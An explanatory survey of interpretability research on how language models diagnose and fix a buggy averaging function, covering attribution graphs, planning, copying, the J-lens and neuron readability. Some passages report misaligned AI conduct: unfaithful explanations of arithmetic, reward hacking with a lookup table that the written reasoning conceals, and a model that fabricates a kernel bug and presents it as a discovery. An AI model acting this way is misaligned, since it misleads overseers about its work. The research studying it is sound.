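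Suppressing the "rabbit" feature at the newline led the model towards "habit" instead and changed the words before the rhyme. Adding a feature for "green", taken from another poem, made "green" a likely ending. The same change at any other token had no effect on the last word. In 25 randomly chosen poems, adding "rabbit" or "green" at the newline made the line end with that word 70% of the time.

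The 70% figure shows that the model can write towards a word placed at the newline, but it doesn't measure how often the model plans by itself. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed such features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan.

Hanna and Ameisen separate two kinds of planning that the rhyme experiment found together. In forward planning, a state that represents a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the state also causes the model to write a lead-up that suits the word. For `mean`, a state for "first" at the end of the prompt might cause the model to write "first" ten words later. It would also be backward planning if, for example, the same state made the model begin with "The loop starts at index 1", which wouldn't lead naturally to "last".

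They tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In one task, the model has to continue "Someone who handles financial records is", where it should write "an" because "accountant" comes next. The largest model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest always wrote "a". Removing the features for the planned word made models fail on "an" cases they had previously got right. Multiplying these features by five corrected many of the failures, but boosting random features did not.

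In couplets, the same models showed forward planning but little backward planning. When the researchers replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for normal rhyming. But the lead-up written during this intervention suited the new rhyme no better than the original lead-up did. When the researchers removed the last word from both versions and had the steered model complete them, it produced the new rhyme about equally often.

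A model has less need to plan a debugging reply than a poem. Either "first" or "last" can follow "the loop skips the", so the model can choose between them when it reaches that word. It can also attend to the code at every token. The rhyme result makes it plausible that a model settles on a diagnosis before writing it, at least if the model is as capable as Haiku, but we can't assume that it does.

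### Planning in code

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, looked for planning in programs that Gemma-2-2B wrote for the MBPP benchmark. To identify planning, they required a feature to promote a token that the model writes later. Subtracting the feature earlier also had to change the next token, change at least one token in between, and remove the later token from the output.

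They applied this method to 60 tasks that the instruction-tuned model solves. The model planned in 13 and improvised in 11, and the results for the other 36 were inconclusive. The same model showed no sign of planning when it completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit".

In one task, the model sorts pairs by their second element with `key=lambda x: x[1]`. A feature already promotes the `1` before the model writes the comma that introduces the key. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, so the `1` never appeared and the program failed its test.

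This result has a simpler explanation than planning. Closing the bracket leaves no place for the key, so the `1` would disappear whatever made the model close it. A stricter test would suppress the feature, force the model to write the comma anyway, and check whether it still writes the `1`.

Another of their examples is less convincing. The model has to compute tetrahedral numbers, and the researchers trace its plan for a `2` in the formula back to layer 0 at the word "find", near the start of the prompt. If the prompt has the usual form, "Write a function to find the n-th tetrahedral number", the word "tetrahedral" comes after "find", so the feature at "find" could promote `2` in general but couldn't represent a plan for this formula.

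The base model, Gemma-2-2B without instruction tuning, solved all 11 of the improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. On the tetrahedral numbers task, some of its features promoted the correct `2`, while others promoted a minus sign that belongs to a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus sign's features produced the correct formula. So a model may have several candidate continuations active at once, and a wrong fix could come from selecting the wrong one.

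The method can't determine whether a model plans the fix for `mean`, because every token of `range(len(xs))` already appears in the user's code. Nainani and colleagues draw no conclusion when the later token is in the prompt, since the model might be attending to it there. The word "first" in the diagnosis would be easier to test, as long as the user hasn't written it.

### Copying the function and changing one line

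Most of the fix is the user's own code, which the model can copy. Many language models have attention heads called induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the score of the token that followed it. When the model has written `total +=` in the fix, such a head can attend to the `xs` after `+=` in the user's version and raise its score. This explains how a model can reproduce a variable name that it never saw in training.

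Copying alone would also reproduce the bug. After `range(`, the user's code continues with `1`, so a head that copies faithfully raises the score of `1`. To fix the function, the model has to score `len` higher at that point:

```
user's code:   for i in range(1, len(xs)):
fix:           for i in range(len(xs)):
```

After `len`, the model can go back to copying, because the original line also contains `len(xs)`. The logit margin between `len` and `1` after `range(` is therefore the most direct measure of the choice, although the state responsible for it may occur much earlier.

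A researcher could separate the two processes by renaming `xs` to an arbitrary name such as `qv`. The model can't have memorised a correct averaging function with that name, so it must get `qv` from the prompt. The researcher could then ablate the heads that copy it. If the model writes the wrong name but still begins with `range(len(`, copying the name and choosing the change depend on different components. If it goes back to `range(1,`, the choice also depends on something those heads carry. If the margin for `len` increases, those heads were probably copying the bug as well.

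Models asked to fix a failed program sometimes return it unchanged. *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (2026) studied models that try again after their code fails a test. On the BigCodeBench benchmark, 28% of the new attempts were identical to the failed program. When the model also received an execution trace, which records what happens as the program runs, the share fell to 8%. On HumanEval, it fell from 23% to 6%.

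The trace evidently prompted the model to change the program, but the change didn't necessarily fix the bug. When the failing test was hidden from the model, repairing the old program worked no better than writing a new one. The study measures only the programs, so it doesn't show whether the trace weakened copying or led the model to override it.

### A correct sum with the wrong explanation

The diagnosis describes what is wrong with `mean`. It often also includes a claim about how the model found the bug, such as "I traced the loop and found that it adds only 4 and 6". We can check what the loop adds by running the code, but not whether the model traced it.

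Lindsey and colleagues found a case where such a claim was false. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59. In the attribution graph, one path estimates the sum at about 92. Another handles only the last digits, where a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" leads to "ends in 5". Together, the two paths give the model's answer, 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This method is taught in school and gives the right answer, but it does not appear in the graph. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, whereas training shaped its circuits for adding directly.

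A model could explain a bug in the same way. Programmers often describe tracing a loop, so the model could imitate them and say it traced the loop even if it recognised `range(1, len(xs))` as a familiar bug. A correct diagnosis is therefore not evidence that the model correctly described how it found the bug. The addition result is only one case, though, and the model gave its explanation after the answer. Reasoning written before the answer is more likely to influence it.

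### Reasoning written before the answer

When generating its answer, a model can use the steps it has already written, and some evidence suggests that models do. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* sorted mistakes in models' written reasoning about code execution into nine categories. Giving the models a tool corrected 58% of the errors in the computation category. We would expect this if the final answer depends on the calculation before it, although a tool might also supply the answer more directly.

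Lindsey and colleagues compared a model's written steps with the computation behind them in three cases. In one, Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, and the graph of its computation showed it using the square root of 64, as its written reasoning indicated. In another, it had to compute the cosine of 23423. It wrote that it was using a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph showed no real calculation.

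In the remaining case, the model had to multiply that cosine by 5, and the user said they had worked out the answer as 4. The model wrote 0.8 for the cosine, which, according to the graph, it got by dividing the user's 4 by 5. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 made 0.8 less likely. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the model's reasoning consistently led to the new one. In the square-root problem, the model kept the correct result whatever the user suggested.

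The same thing could happen with `mean`, and it would be harder to notice because every step could be correct. The model could work back from the reported 3.33 and still write "the loop adds 4 and 6, so `total` is 10". Changing the report to 2.67 would test this. The model should write that `total` is 8 if it worked back from the report, but if it added the elements, it should still write 10 and that the report doesn't match.

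*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) measured how often models acknowledge a hint that changed their answer to a difficult multiple-choice question. Four other language models judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. Qwen3-8B acknowledged it in 89.4% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%.

They also looked for measures that don't need a planted hint. One uses the gradient, which here means how much a small change to each token's vector would affect the model's score for its answer. If g is the size of that effect, then

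```
reliance on prompt    = Σ g over prompt tokens    / Σ g over all tokens
reliance on reasoning = Σ g over reasoning tokens / Σ g over all tokens
```

If the prompt's tokens add up to 3, the reasoning's to 6 and the answer's own to 1, the model's reliance is 0.3 on the prompt and 0.6 on the reasoning. As expected, the model that acknowledged hints more often relied more on its reasoning and less on the prompt. But only two models were compared, so a measure unrelated to faithfulness would have had a 50% chance of ranking them correctly. One of the other measures, which blocks the answer from reading the reasoning, ranked them in the wrong order.

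Their code-repair task is closer to debugging. The model receives faulty code and some tests, and training rewards it for code that passes those tests. It can earn the reward with a lookup table that stores the expected results. For `mean`, that might be:

```python
def mean(xs):
    if xs == [2, 4, 6]:
        return 4
```

A model may take a shortcut in its code but describe a real search for the bug in its reasoning. Jia and colleagues report that ordinary training can increase the reward while the reasoning leaves the shortcut out. When they changed how the model learns from its attempts, for example by stopping the answer from attending to the prompt during training updates, the reasoning revealed the shortcut more often.

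Even when that attention is blocked, the answer can use information that the written reasoning doesn't mention, because attention heads read the internal states at the reasoning tokens, and those states can carry information from the prompt. A sentence can therefore affect the answer in ways that nobody could discover by reading it. Evidence about programming in particular is still limited. *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (2026) notes that earlier studies of written reasoning mostly used maths, symbolic problems or broad reasoning tests.

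### What a model can report

If a model's explanation can differ from its computation, we need to know which internal states the model can report in that explanation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) investigated this mainly in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a tool that lists the words an internal state makes the model more likely to write, either immediately or later.

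For each layer, they measured how a small change to the residual stream affects the final layer at the same token and at later ones. They averaged the result over 1,000 prompts, which gives one matrix per layer:

```
J(ℓ) = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t),  for t′ ≥ t
lens = softmax(W_U norm(J(ℓ) h_ℓ(t)))
```

Here h_ℓ(t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t, and W_U turns a final-layer vector into a score for every token. The averaging is meant to keep a state's typical effect on what the model writes across many contexts and remove effects specific to one prompt. Each word then has its own direction in each layer. The researchers use "J-space" for the part of a state that a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, can reproduce. It accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the model's states.

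In one experiment, the model had to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer, and when the researchers swapped the directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby", the model named rugby. This is less surprising because they had defined the directions by their effect on output. So they also took concept representations found without the lens and split each into the part inside J-space and the rest. Swapping the parts inside J-space brought the new word into the model's top five on 59% of trials, compared with only 5% for swapping the rest, which held about 93% of the variation.

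The same directions also affect reasoning that the model doesn't write down. Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. Swapping "spider" for "ant" inside the model changed the answer to 6. Across 50 such questions, swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time. The researchers also found planning in a couplet whose first line ends in "night". Swapping the planned "fight" for "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too.

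However, models also use representations outside J-space. In one test, a model read a Spanish passage while researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in J-space. The model then named French as the language and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Continuing the passage required the model to represent the language, but didn't depend on the representation it used to name the language.

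Another test casts more doubt on explanations given afterwards. The model continued a text with lines of a fixed width and broke its lines at about the right width, while the lens showed almost no numbers. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in J-space and the model answered correctly. Changing those numbers changed the answer from 46 to 65, but a similar change did not move the line breaks. Asking a model how it found a bug could likewise bring information into J-space that the model never used in that form when it made the diagnosis.

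J-space can also hold the results of steps without showing how the model carried them out. On `( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7`, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers of Claude Opus 4.5. A model could truthfully report that it reached 21 and still misdescribe how it added 4 and 17, as Haiku misdescribed how it added 36 and 59. For `mean`, the model might correctly report a total of 10 but be unable to report how it calculated that total.

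Writing steps down makes a model less dependent on J-space. The researchers removed the strongest directions at each token and tested Sonnet 4.5 on maths word problems. Its accuracy fell much less when it wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. They interpret this as the model writing down what it would otherwise have to hold internally. This is some of the better evidence that written steps help a model reach its answer, though the problems weren't about code.

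In one of the study's examples, the lens indicates that Sonnet 4.5 has detected a bug in code it is reading. This is encouraging for debugging, but a single readout doesn't show that this internal state led to a diagnosis. The lens handles only words that are single tokens, so it could miss a concept such as "off by one". Swaps worked poorly for small numbers, which may limit the method's use for following `total`.

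Dehaene and Naccache (2026) wrote an outside commentary on the work, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, after several rounds of discussion with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey, and the study changed partly in response to their questions. The commentary isn't an independent replication, but others can test the method on open models using the readouts available on Neuronpedia.

A model may not report something even when it could. During a coding session, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in an operating system's kernel, then decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. Gurnee and colleagues found "panic" in the lens at the comma where the model changed course, and "fake" at the word "add", before anything in its text suggested deception.

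## How much of a whole debugging answer can be traced today

Researchers have studied nearly every step a model might need to diagnose and fix `mean`, but never all in the same answer. The table lists the closest experiment for each step.

| Step | Best evidence | Model and task | Causal? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect `xs` with [2, 4, 6] | Wu and colleagues followed a digit along a chain of assignments | 12-layer model trained only on such programs | Yes, swapping the stored digit changed the answer as predicted in 92% of cases | The same test in an assistant |
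| Run the loop | Chen and colleagues found layers that help turn a loop's result into an answer | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, programs with one-digit answers | Only for the late MLPs | A swap of `total` partway through a loop |
| Work out what the code should do | Abdelsalam and colleagues traced a misleading comment to unchanged tokens in the code | Four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, short functions | Yes, for a token and a layer | The heads that move the information, and a real bug report |
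| Compare the code with the report | Kamath and colleagues found heads that respond to a match or a clash | Claude 3.5 Haiku, simple facts and sums | Yes, on a few prompts | A clash between code and a report |
| Represent that the code is wrong | Templeton and colleagues found a code-error feature | Claude 3 Sonnet, errors that mostly crash the program | Yes, but only at extreme strengths | A bug that lets the program run normally |
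| Represent which bug it is | No direct test | | | A swap between two bugs in nearly identical functions |
| Settle on the diagnosis | Lindsey and colleagues replaced a planned rhyme | Claude 3.5 Haiku, couplets | Yes, 70% of the time | The same test on a diagnosis |
| Write the fix | Nainani and colleagues suppressed a feature for a later token | Gemma-2-2B, short programs | Yes, but planning isn't the only explanation | A test of how the model avoids copying the bug |
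| Describe how it found the bug | Lindsey and colleagues caught a written calculation that worked back from the user's answer | Claude 3.5 Haiku, multiplying a cosine by 5 | Yes, for one problem | The same test with a bug report |

The first row has the strongest evidence, but its model is the least like an assistant: it is small and was never trained on English. The Claude models are assistants, but the experiments on them concern rhymes, sums and crashes. The most complete trace of any coding behaviour is probably the 12-node circuit for closing a string, but it explains only a choice between two tokens in a model built to be easy to interpret.

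Even if researchers confirmed every row in a single assistant, they would still need to test the links between the steps. For simulation, the comparing heads have to read the state that holds 10 after the loop, and the result of their comparison has to be what later raises the score of "first". Nine steps in a line have eight such links, and a link can fail even if the researcher is right about the steps on both sides. In Chen and colleagues' tests, for example, the answer usually became readable well before it became usable. If the model compares the code with the report in that gap, it may get the number from another state.

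The experiments also describe different kinds of object: directions that store a digit in one, an SAE feature in another, and heads or whole MLP layers in others. These don't simply combine into one circuit, and Kumar and colleagues showed that whether a search finds a circuit can depend on how many components it is allowed to keep.

### Counting the graphs for one reply

An attribution graph explains one output token, and a reply about `mean` might have 150. Suppose the prompt has 100 tokens and about 100 features are active at each position. The graph for the first reply token starts with about 10,000 active features. The graph for the last token also includes features from the 149 reply tokens before it, so it starts with about 24,900.

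Pruning makes each graph much smaller. If every graph shrank to 55 nodes, as the graph for one acronym prompt did, 150 graphs would still contain 8,250 nodes, although many would recur. If reading one graph took two hours, reading the graphs for the whole reply would take 300 hours. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying insight from about a quarter of their prompts. At that rate, about 38 of the 150 graphs would provide one, and the graph for "first" might not be among them. *CodeCircuit* shows that a computer can draw graphs for many lines of code, but its classifier used only summary statistics, so nobody had to interpret the graphs.

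Most of the 150 graphs aren't needed. Researchers can find the tokens worth tracing by forcing a different token at each position, letting the model continue, and seeing whether the diagnosis or the fix changes. With 20 continuations per position, this takes 3,000 runs, which is little effort compared with reading the graphs. It is also better than tracing only the tokens the model was unsure about, which could leave out the diagnosis, because after "the loop skips the" the model may give "first" a probability of 99%.

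Suppose this leaves five tokens, including "first" in the diagnosis and `len` in the fix. If the strongest path to `len` starts at "first", the fix depended on the written diagnosis. The researcher then has to continue in the graph for "first", which may lead back to a third token.

The path may also begin at a token outside the five. Changing a comma might not affect the diagnosis, but the model's state at that comma can still carry information from the code. A 150-token reply contains 11,175 pairs of tokens, and any pair could be part of the path. A researcher who reads five graphs can therefore find important paths but can't rule out others.

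### When Python does part of the work

Many programmers now use agents, which are language models that can read files, run tests and receive the results as text. Suppose an agent takes 20 turns to fix a bug, and in each turn it writes 200 tokens and receives 1,500 tokens of tool output. Each of the 4,000 tokens it writes could have its own graph. The last graph would cover about 34,000 tokens and 3.4 million active features.

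Tool use also moves some of the computation out of the model. If the agent adds a line that prints `total` after each pass and runs `mean([2, 4, 6])`, Python prints 4 and 10 and returns 3.33. The model didn't compute these numbers, so a graph for "first" would end at their tokens in the tool output. This part of the answer is easier to explain because we know what Python did. The researcher still has to explain why the agent chose to print `total` and how it concluded from 4 and 10 that the first element was missing.

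The researcher could test how much the agent relies on the run by editing the tool output. The faulty loop would stay in the file, but the output would show totals of 2, 6 and 12 and a result of 4. An agent that relies on the run should conclude that the function works on this list, while one that recognises the faulty loop should still report the bug. The agent might also detect the conflict and run the function again. This test works on models whose weights aren't public, but it measures only how the input affects the answer.

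### Attempts on realistic failures

Microsoft's *Debug-XAI* is a toolkit for investigating model mistakes on realistic benchmarks. It accompanies *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, a 2026 paper by Tan, Zhang and colleagues. The toolkit has notebooks for benchmarks of short programming problems (HumanEval), maths and instruction following.

A user of the toolkit picks an incorrect token that the model wrote and an alternative, then traces the difference between their scores:

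```
Δℓ = ℓ(incorrect token) − ℓ(alternative)
```

Suppose a model is writing `mean` from scratch and, after `range(`, gives `1` a score of 12 and `len` a score of 11. The toolkit uses layer-wise relevance propagation to pass the difference of 1 backwards through the layers, dividing it among earlier states according to how much each contributed. A positive share for a word in the prompt, such as 0.7, means that the word favoured `1`, and a negative share, such as −0.2, means that it favoured `len`.

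The toolkit can also compare the incorrect token with the average of the top tokens or of all tokens. Comparing `1` with all tokens would mostly highlight whatever makes the model write code at this point. Comparing it with `len` is more useful for explaining the model's mistake, but the researcher has to know the right token. That is harder when the program fails because something is missing, such as a null check.

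The graphs connect states at particular tokens and layers. They can show that the state at the word "average" mattered without showing what it represented, although the toolkit can then narrow the search to neurons. The toolkit's main technical contribution is speed. Finding the edges for n states would normally take n backward passes, but processing B states at a time reduces this to n/B, rounded up. With 10,000 states in batches of 64, that is 157 passes. Microsoft says this makes graphs practical for prompts of more than 10,000 tokens, which would suit an agent's long history.

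This kind of attribution could be applied to a failed diagnosis, for example by comparing "last" with "first". But HumanEval tests whether a model can write code, so its failures aren't failed diagnoses. Geiger and colleagues showed that dividing up a score doesn't identify an algorithm. The repository includes no data, prompts or traces, so checking a failure case requires obtaining the benchmark and rerunning the analysis.

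*From Observation to Explanation* (Rahman, 2026) has the more ambitious aim of finding the circuits behind defects in generated code and intervening on them. It is a plan for a doctoral thesis, and its completed studies examine the code that models write, not the models' internals.

One of these studies followed 223,997 lines of code in 156 open-source projects. Corrections made up 49.1% of later changes to code written by an autonomous agent, compared with 37.9% for human code. Another tested seven models on 400 Python classes from real projects. Models that scored 84% to 89% on an artificial benchmark got only 24% to 35% of these classes right. Three kinds of error accounted for 84% of the failures, including references to parts of an object that don't exist. A third study measured how easily classifiers recognise code written by models. These studies can help researchers choose which mistakes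 to explain, but they don't explain why models make them.

The one result about internals is preliminary. Rahman used activation patching on two code models, with 1.3 and 1.5 billion parameters, to study how they choose between names such as `cv2` and `opencv` for the same library. Changing the context changed the model's choice, and Rahman concludes that the models have the knowledge and retrieve the name from context. The paper gives no effect size, number of prompts or control for this result. As reported, the result shows that context affects the choice but doesn't identify the circuit that uses the context.

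The other mechanistic experiments, which are still planned, include tests on larger models of about 7 billion parameters, a search for the circuits behind references to non-existent attributes, and a search for the tokens where an agent's defects begin. The repair system is due in the final year. Rahman intends to score it partly on whether each repair targets the circuit that the analysis identified as the cause. A repair could pass this check even if the analysis identified the wrong circuit. Gu and colleagues found little overlap between the neurons identified as the cause and the neurons that were best to edit for a repair, so the identified cause needs to be tested separately.

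### Making tracing cheaper

Tracing a larger model requires tools trained for that model, and training them is expensive. Neuronpedia lists SAEs for many open models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. But attribution graphs usually need transcoders, and the largest model covered by *circuit-tracer* or *Gemma Scope 2* has 27 billion parameters.

Learned features have also been less dependable than researchers hoped. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a guide for outsiders, reports that different teams mapped the same model and got different results. Features that had looked precise turned out to be vague. This fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that an SAE with the wrong sparsity learns the wrong features.

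Building circuits from the model's own neurons avoids training a dictionary. Apart from a constant, the neurons' contributions add up exactly to the MLP's output, so there is no transcoder error to leave part of the answer unexplained. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, so a circuit need not contain far more neurons than it would features. The paper uses this finding to build a gradient-based method for tracing circuits. A gradient measures the effect of a small change, so the circuit's connections are still estimates that need testing by intervention.

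Language models can do some of the labelling. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had agents experiment on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, and write a short description of each. Another model then used the descriptions to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy. The descriptions also helped the agents write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

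Random text is an easy comparison, though. If a neuron responds to every Python loop but is described as detecting "off-by-one loops", the wrong description could still score well because most random passages contain no loop. For debugging, the comparison should be between faulty loops and correct ones that look similar.

In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its activations with ones predicted from its description. When the neuron was strongly active, the replacement undid 73% of the damage they considered recoverable. The descriptions evidently capture much of what the neurons do, but what they miss could matter for telling one bug from another.

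Reading an attribution graph requires labelling individual neurons and grouping the nodes that play the same role on a given prompt. Ameisen and colleagues did this grouping by hand.

### The argument that neurons are readable

Circuits made of neurons are useful only if people can tell what the neurons do. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they usually can, though he calls the essay a working hypothesis.

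Researchers had turned to SAEs because many neurons seemed polysemantic, responding to unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network without enough neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. A famous example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an image model, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, who co-wrote the 2020 study that used this model to introduce superposition, now thinks the neuron detects V shapes. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, it also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect.

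Cammarata thinks most other cases come from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to respond to more, related patterns during training. One language neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

He also retrained the image model with an improved architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were in the new version. This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons didn't cause the problem in that model. It is weaker evidence about language models, which Cammarata audited separately.

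In those audits, Cammarata counted the positive and negative activations of each neuron in Qwen3-32B separately, as two "poles". He estimates that roughly 90% of the poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* also reports a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, about 70% of which had one main meaning. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI had interpreted only 1.7% of that model's neurons.

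A random sample of 500 gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points around 70%, which is enough for a rough estimate. The definition of "one job" affects the estimate much more. Cammarata acknowledges that the share changes with how many weak activations the researcher counts. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats, and one for the Titanic responds weakly to steam engines. If he considers only strong activations, about 97% of neurons aren't arbitrary mixtures, though that figure comes from small samples.

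The measuring tools can also make a neuron's functions look less related than they are. The Titanic neuron seemed to have unrelated functions, but it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it analyzed only the preceding text.

The newsletter thezvi points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable. They come from different models, and even the two GPT-2 XL results used different tools and standards. Cammarata himself treats the percentage as a rough guide to how readable a network is, which seems right.

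### What later studies found

In a companion paper to the essay, Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons have either one group of uses or one group that matters far more than the rest. Some neurons were genuinely polysemantic. They also set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero on each pass through the model, leaving the part of each layer called the shared expert untouched. This raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

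A small share can still be a large number of neurons. The 7.8% kept amounts to 320 neurons per layer for each token, so a model with 40 such layers would use 12,800. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models got larger, but the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. If that trend continues, each neuron in a larger model may be easier to interpret, but a whole answer may involve more of them.

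In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the residual stream. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron can also add the same concept for inputs that have little in common. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

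Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, was less impressed by Cammarata's essay. IBTimes UK quotes him calling it "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and reports that he considers its definition of a single-meaning neuron too loose. He also worries more generally, according to Hindustan Times, that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. For example, a neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks.

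That example is far-fetched, but combinations also matter in ordinary computation. If 12,800 neurons are active on one token, they form about 82 million pairs. The model may use only some of these pairs in a special way, and labels for the individual neurons can't show which.

### What readable neurons would settle about `mean`

If every MLP neuron in an assistant had an accurate label, a researcher would be able to form a hypothesis much faster than by training a transcoder and labelling its features. When the model processes `mean`, for example, the researcher might find active neurons for "starts at the second item" and "result is too low", and later one that adds "first".

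But these neurons could be active however the model reaches its answer. A neuron for "starts at the second item" would count as readable because it responds to one clear feature, but it doesn't detect a bug, since it would also respond to a correct loop that compares each element with the one before it. The neuron that adds "first" might do so for a skipped element, a first draft or the first president, so its label wouldn't explain why it did so here.

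Finding neurons that represent 4 and 10 as running totals would be evidence that the model simulates the code, especially if neither number appeared in the prompt as a total. Not finding them would be harder to interpret, since the model could spread a number over many neurons. In either case, the researcher would have to change the total inside the model and check whether the answer changes as it should if the model is simulating the code. Readable neurons would help the researcher choose what to change.

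Neuron labels would also leave attention unexplained. A neuron works at one token position, so even a perfect label doesn't show why a head attended to the 1 in `range(1, len(xs))`. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, expects researchers to need several tools. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, he describes MLPs as already fairly tractable but proposes different methods for attention and the residual stream.

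### Complete explanations or useful ones

Cammarata hopes for complete reverse engineering. He argues that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts people care about, because each explanation constrains the ones around it, as in a crossword. On this view, it is a mistake to start by searching for a broad concept such as deception, because the model may build deceptive behaviour from smaller parts that nobody has named. Not Boring's *Weekly Dose of Optimism #215* quotes him predicting that "ambitious interpretability will be solved by the time we need it most", as automated scientists improve. The essay suggests that this approach might be most of what we need, but calls that suggestion highly speculative.

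Others doubt that a complete account is possible. Chris Olah of Anthropic, who worked with Cammarata on the 2020 study, has said that much of what neural networks contain may be "effectively unobservable dark matter", according to Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*. If he is right, a researcher could explain every observable mechanism behind a debugging answer and still miss part of how the model produced it.

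The alternative is to seek partial accounts and judge them by whether they are useful for a particular task. Shone and Dunlap (2026) take this approach to safety work in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They used selected neurons without needing to know everything those neurons do. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also steered models about as well as trained methods did and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

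For debugging, a partial account is often enough. A programmer who only needs a working function can test the fix without looking inside the model. A company worried that its assistant accepts false bug reports could vary the code and the report independently to look for the attention heads through which the report influences the answer. It could then measure whether intervening on those heads makes the assistant more reliable, even if nobody knows how the model adds 4 and 6.

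Completeness matters more for claims that the model did not use something. One well-tested path is enough to show that the reported 3.33 contributed to "first", but showing that it played no part requires ruling out every path from the report. Nanda's objection is strongest here. Getting the same answer after deleting the report wouldn't show that the report played no part, because the model might use the report when it is there and recognise the loop when it isn't.
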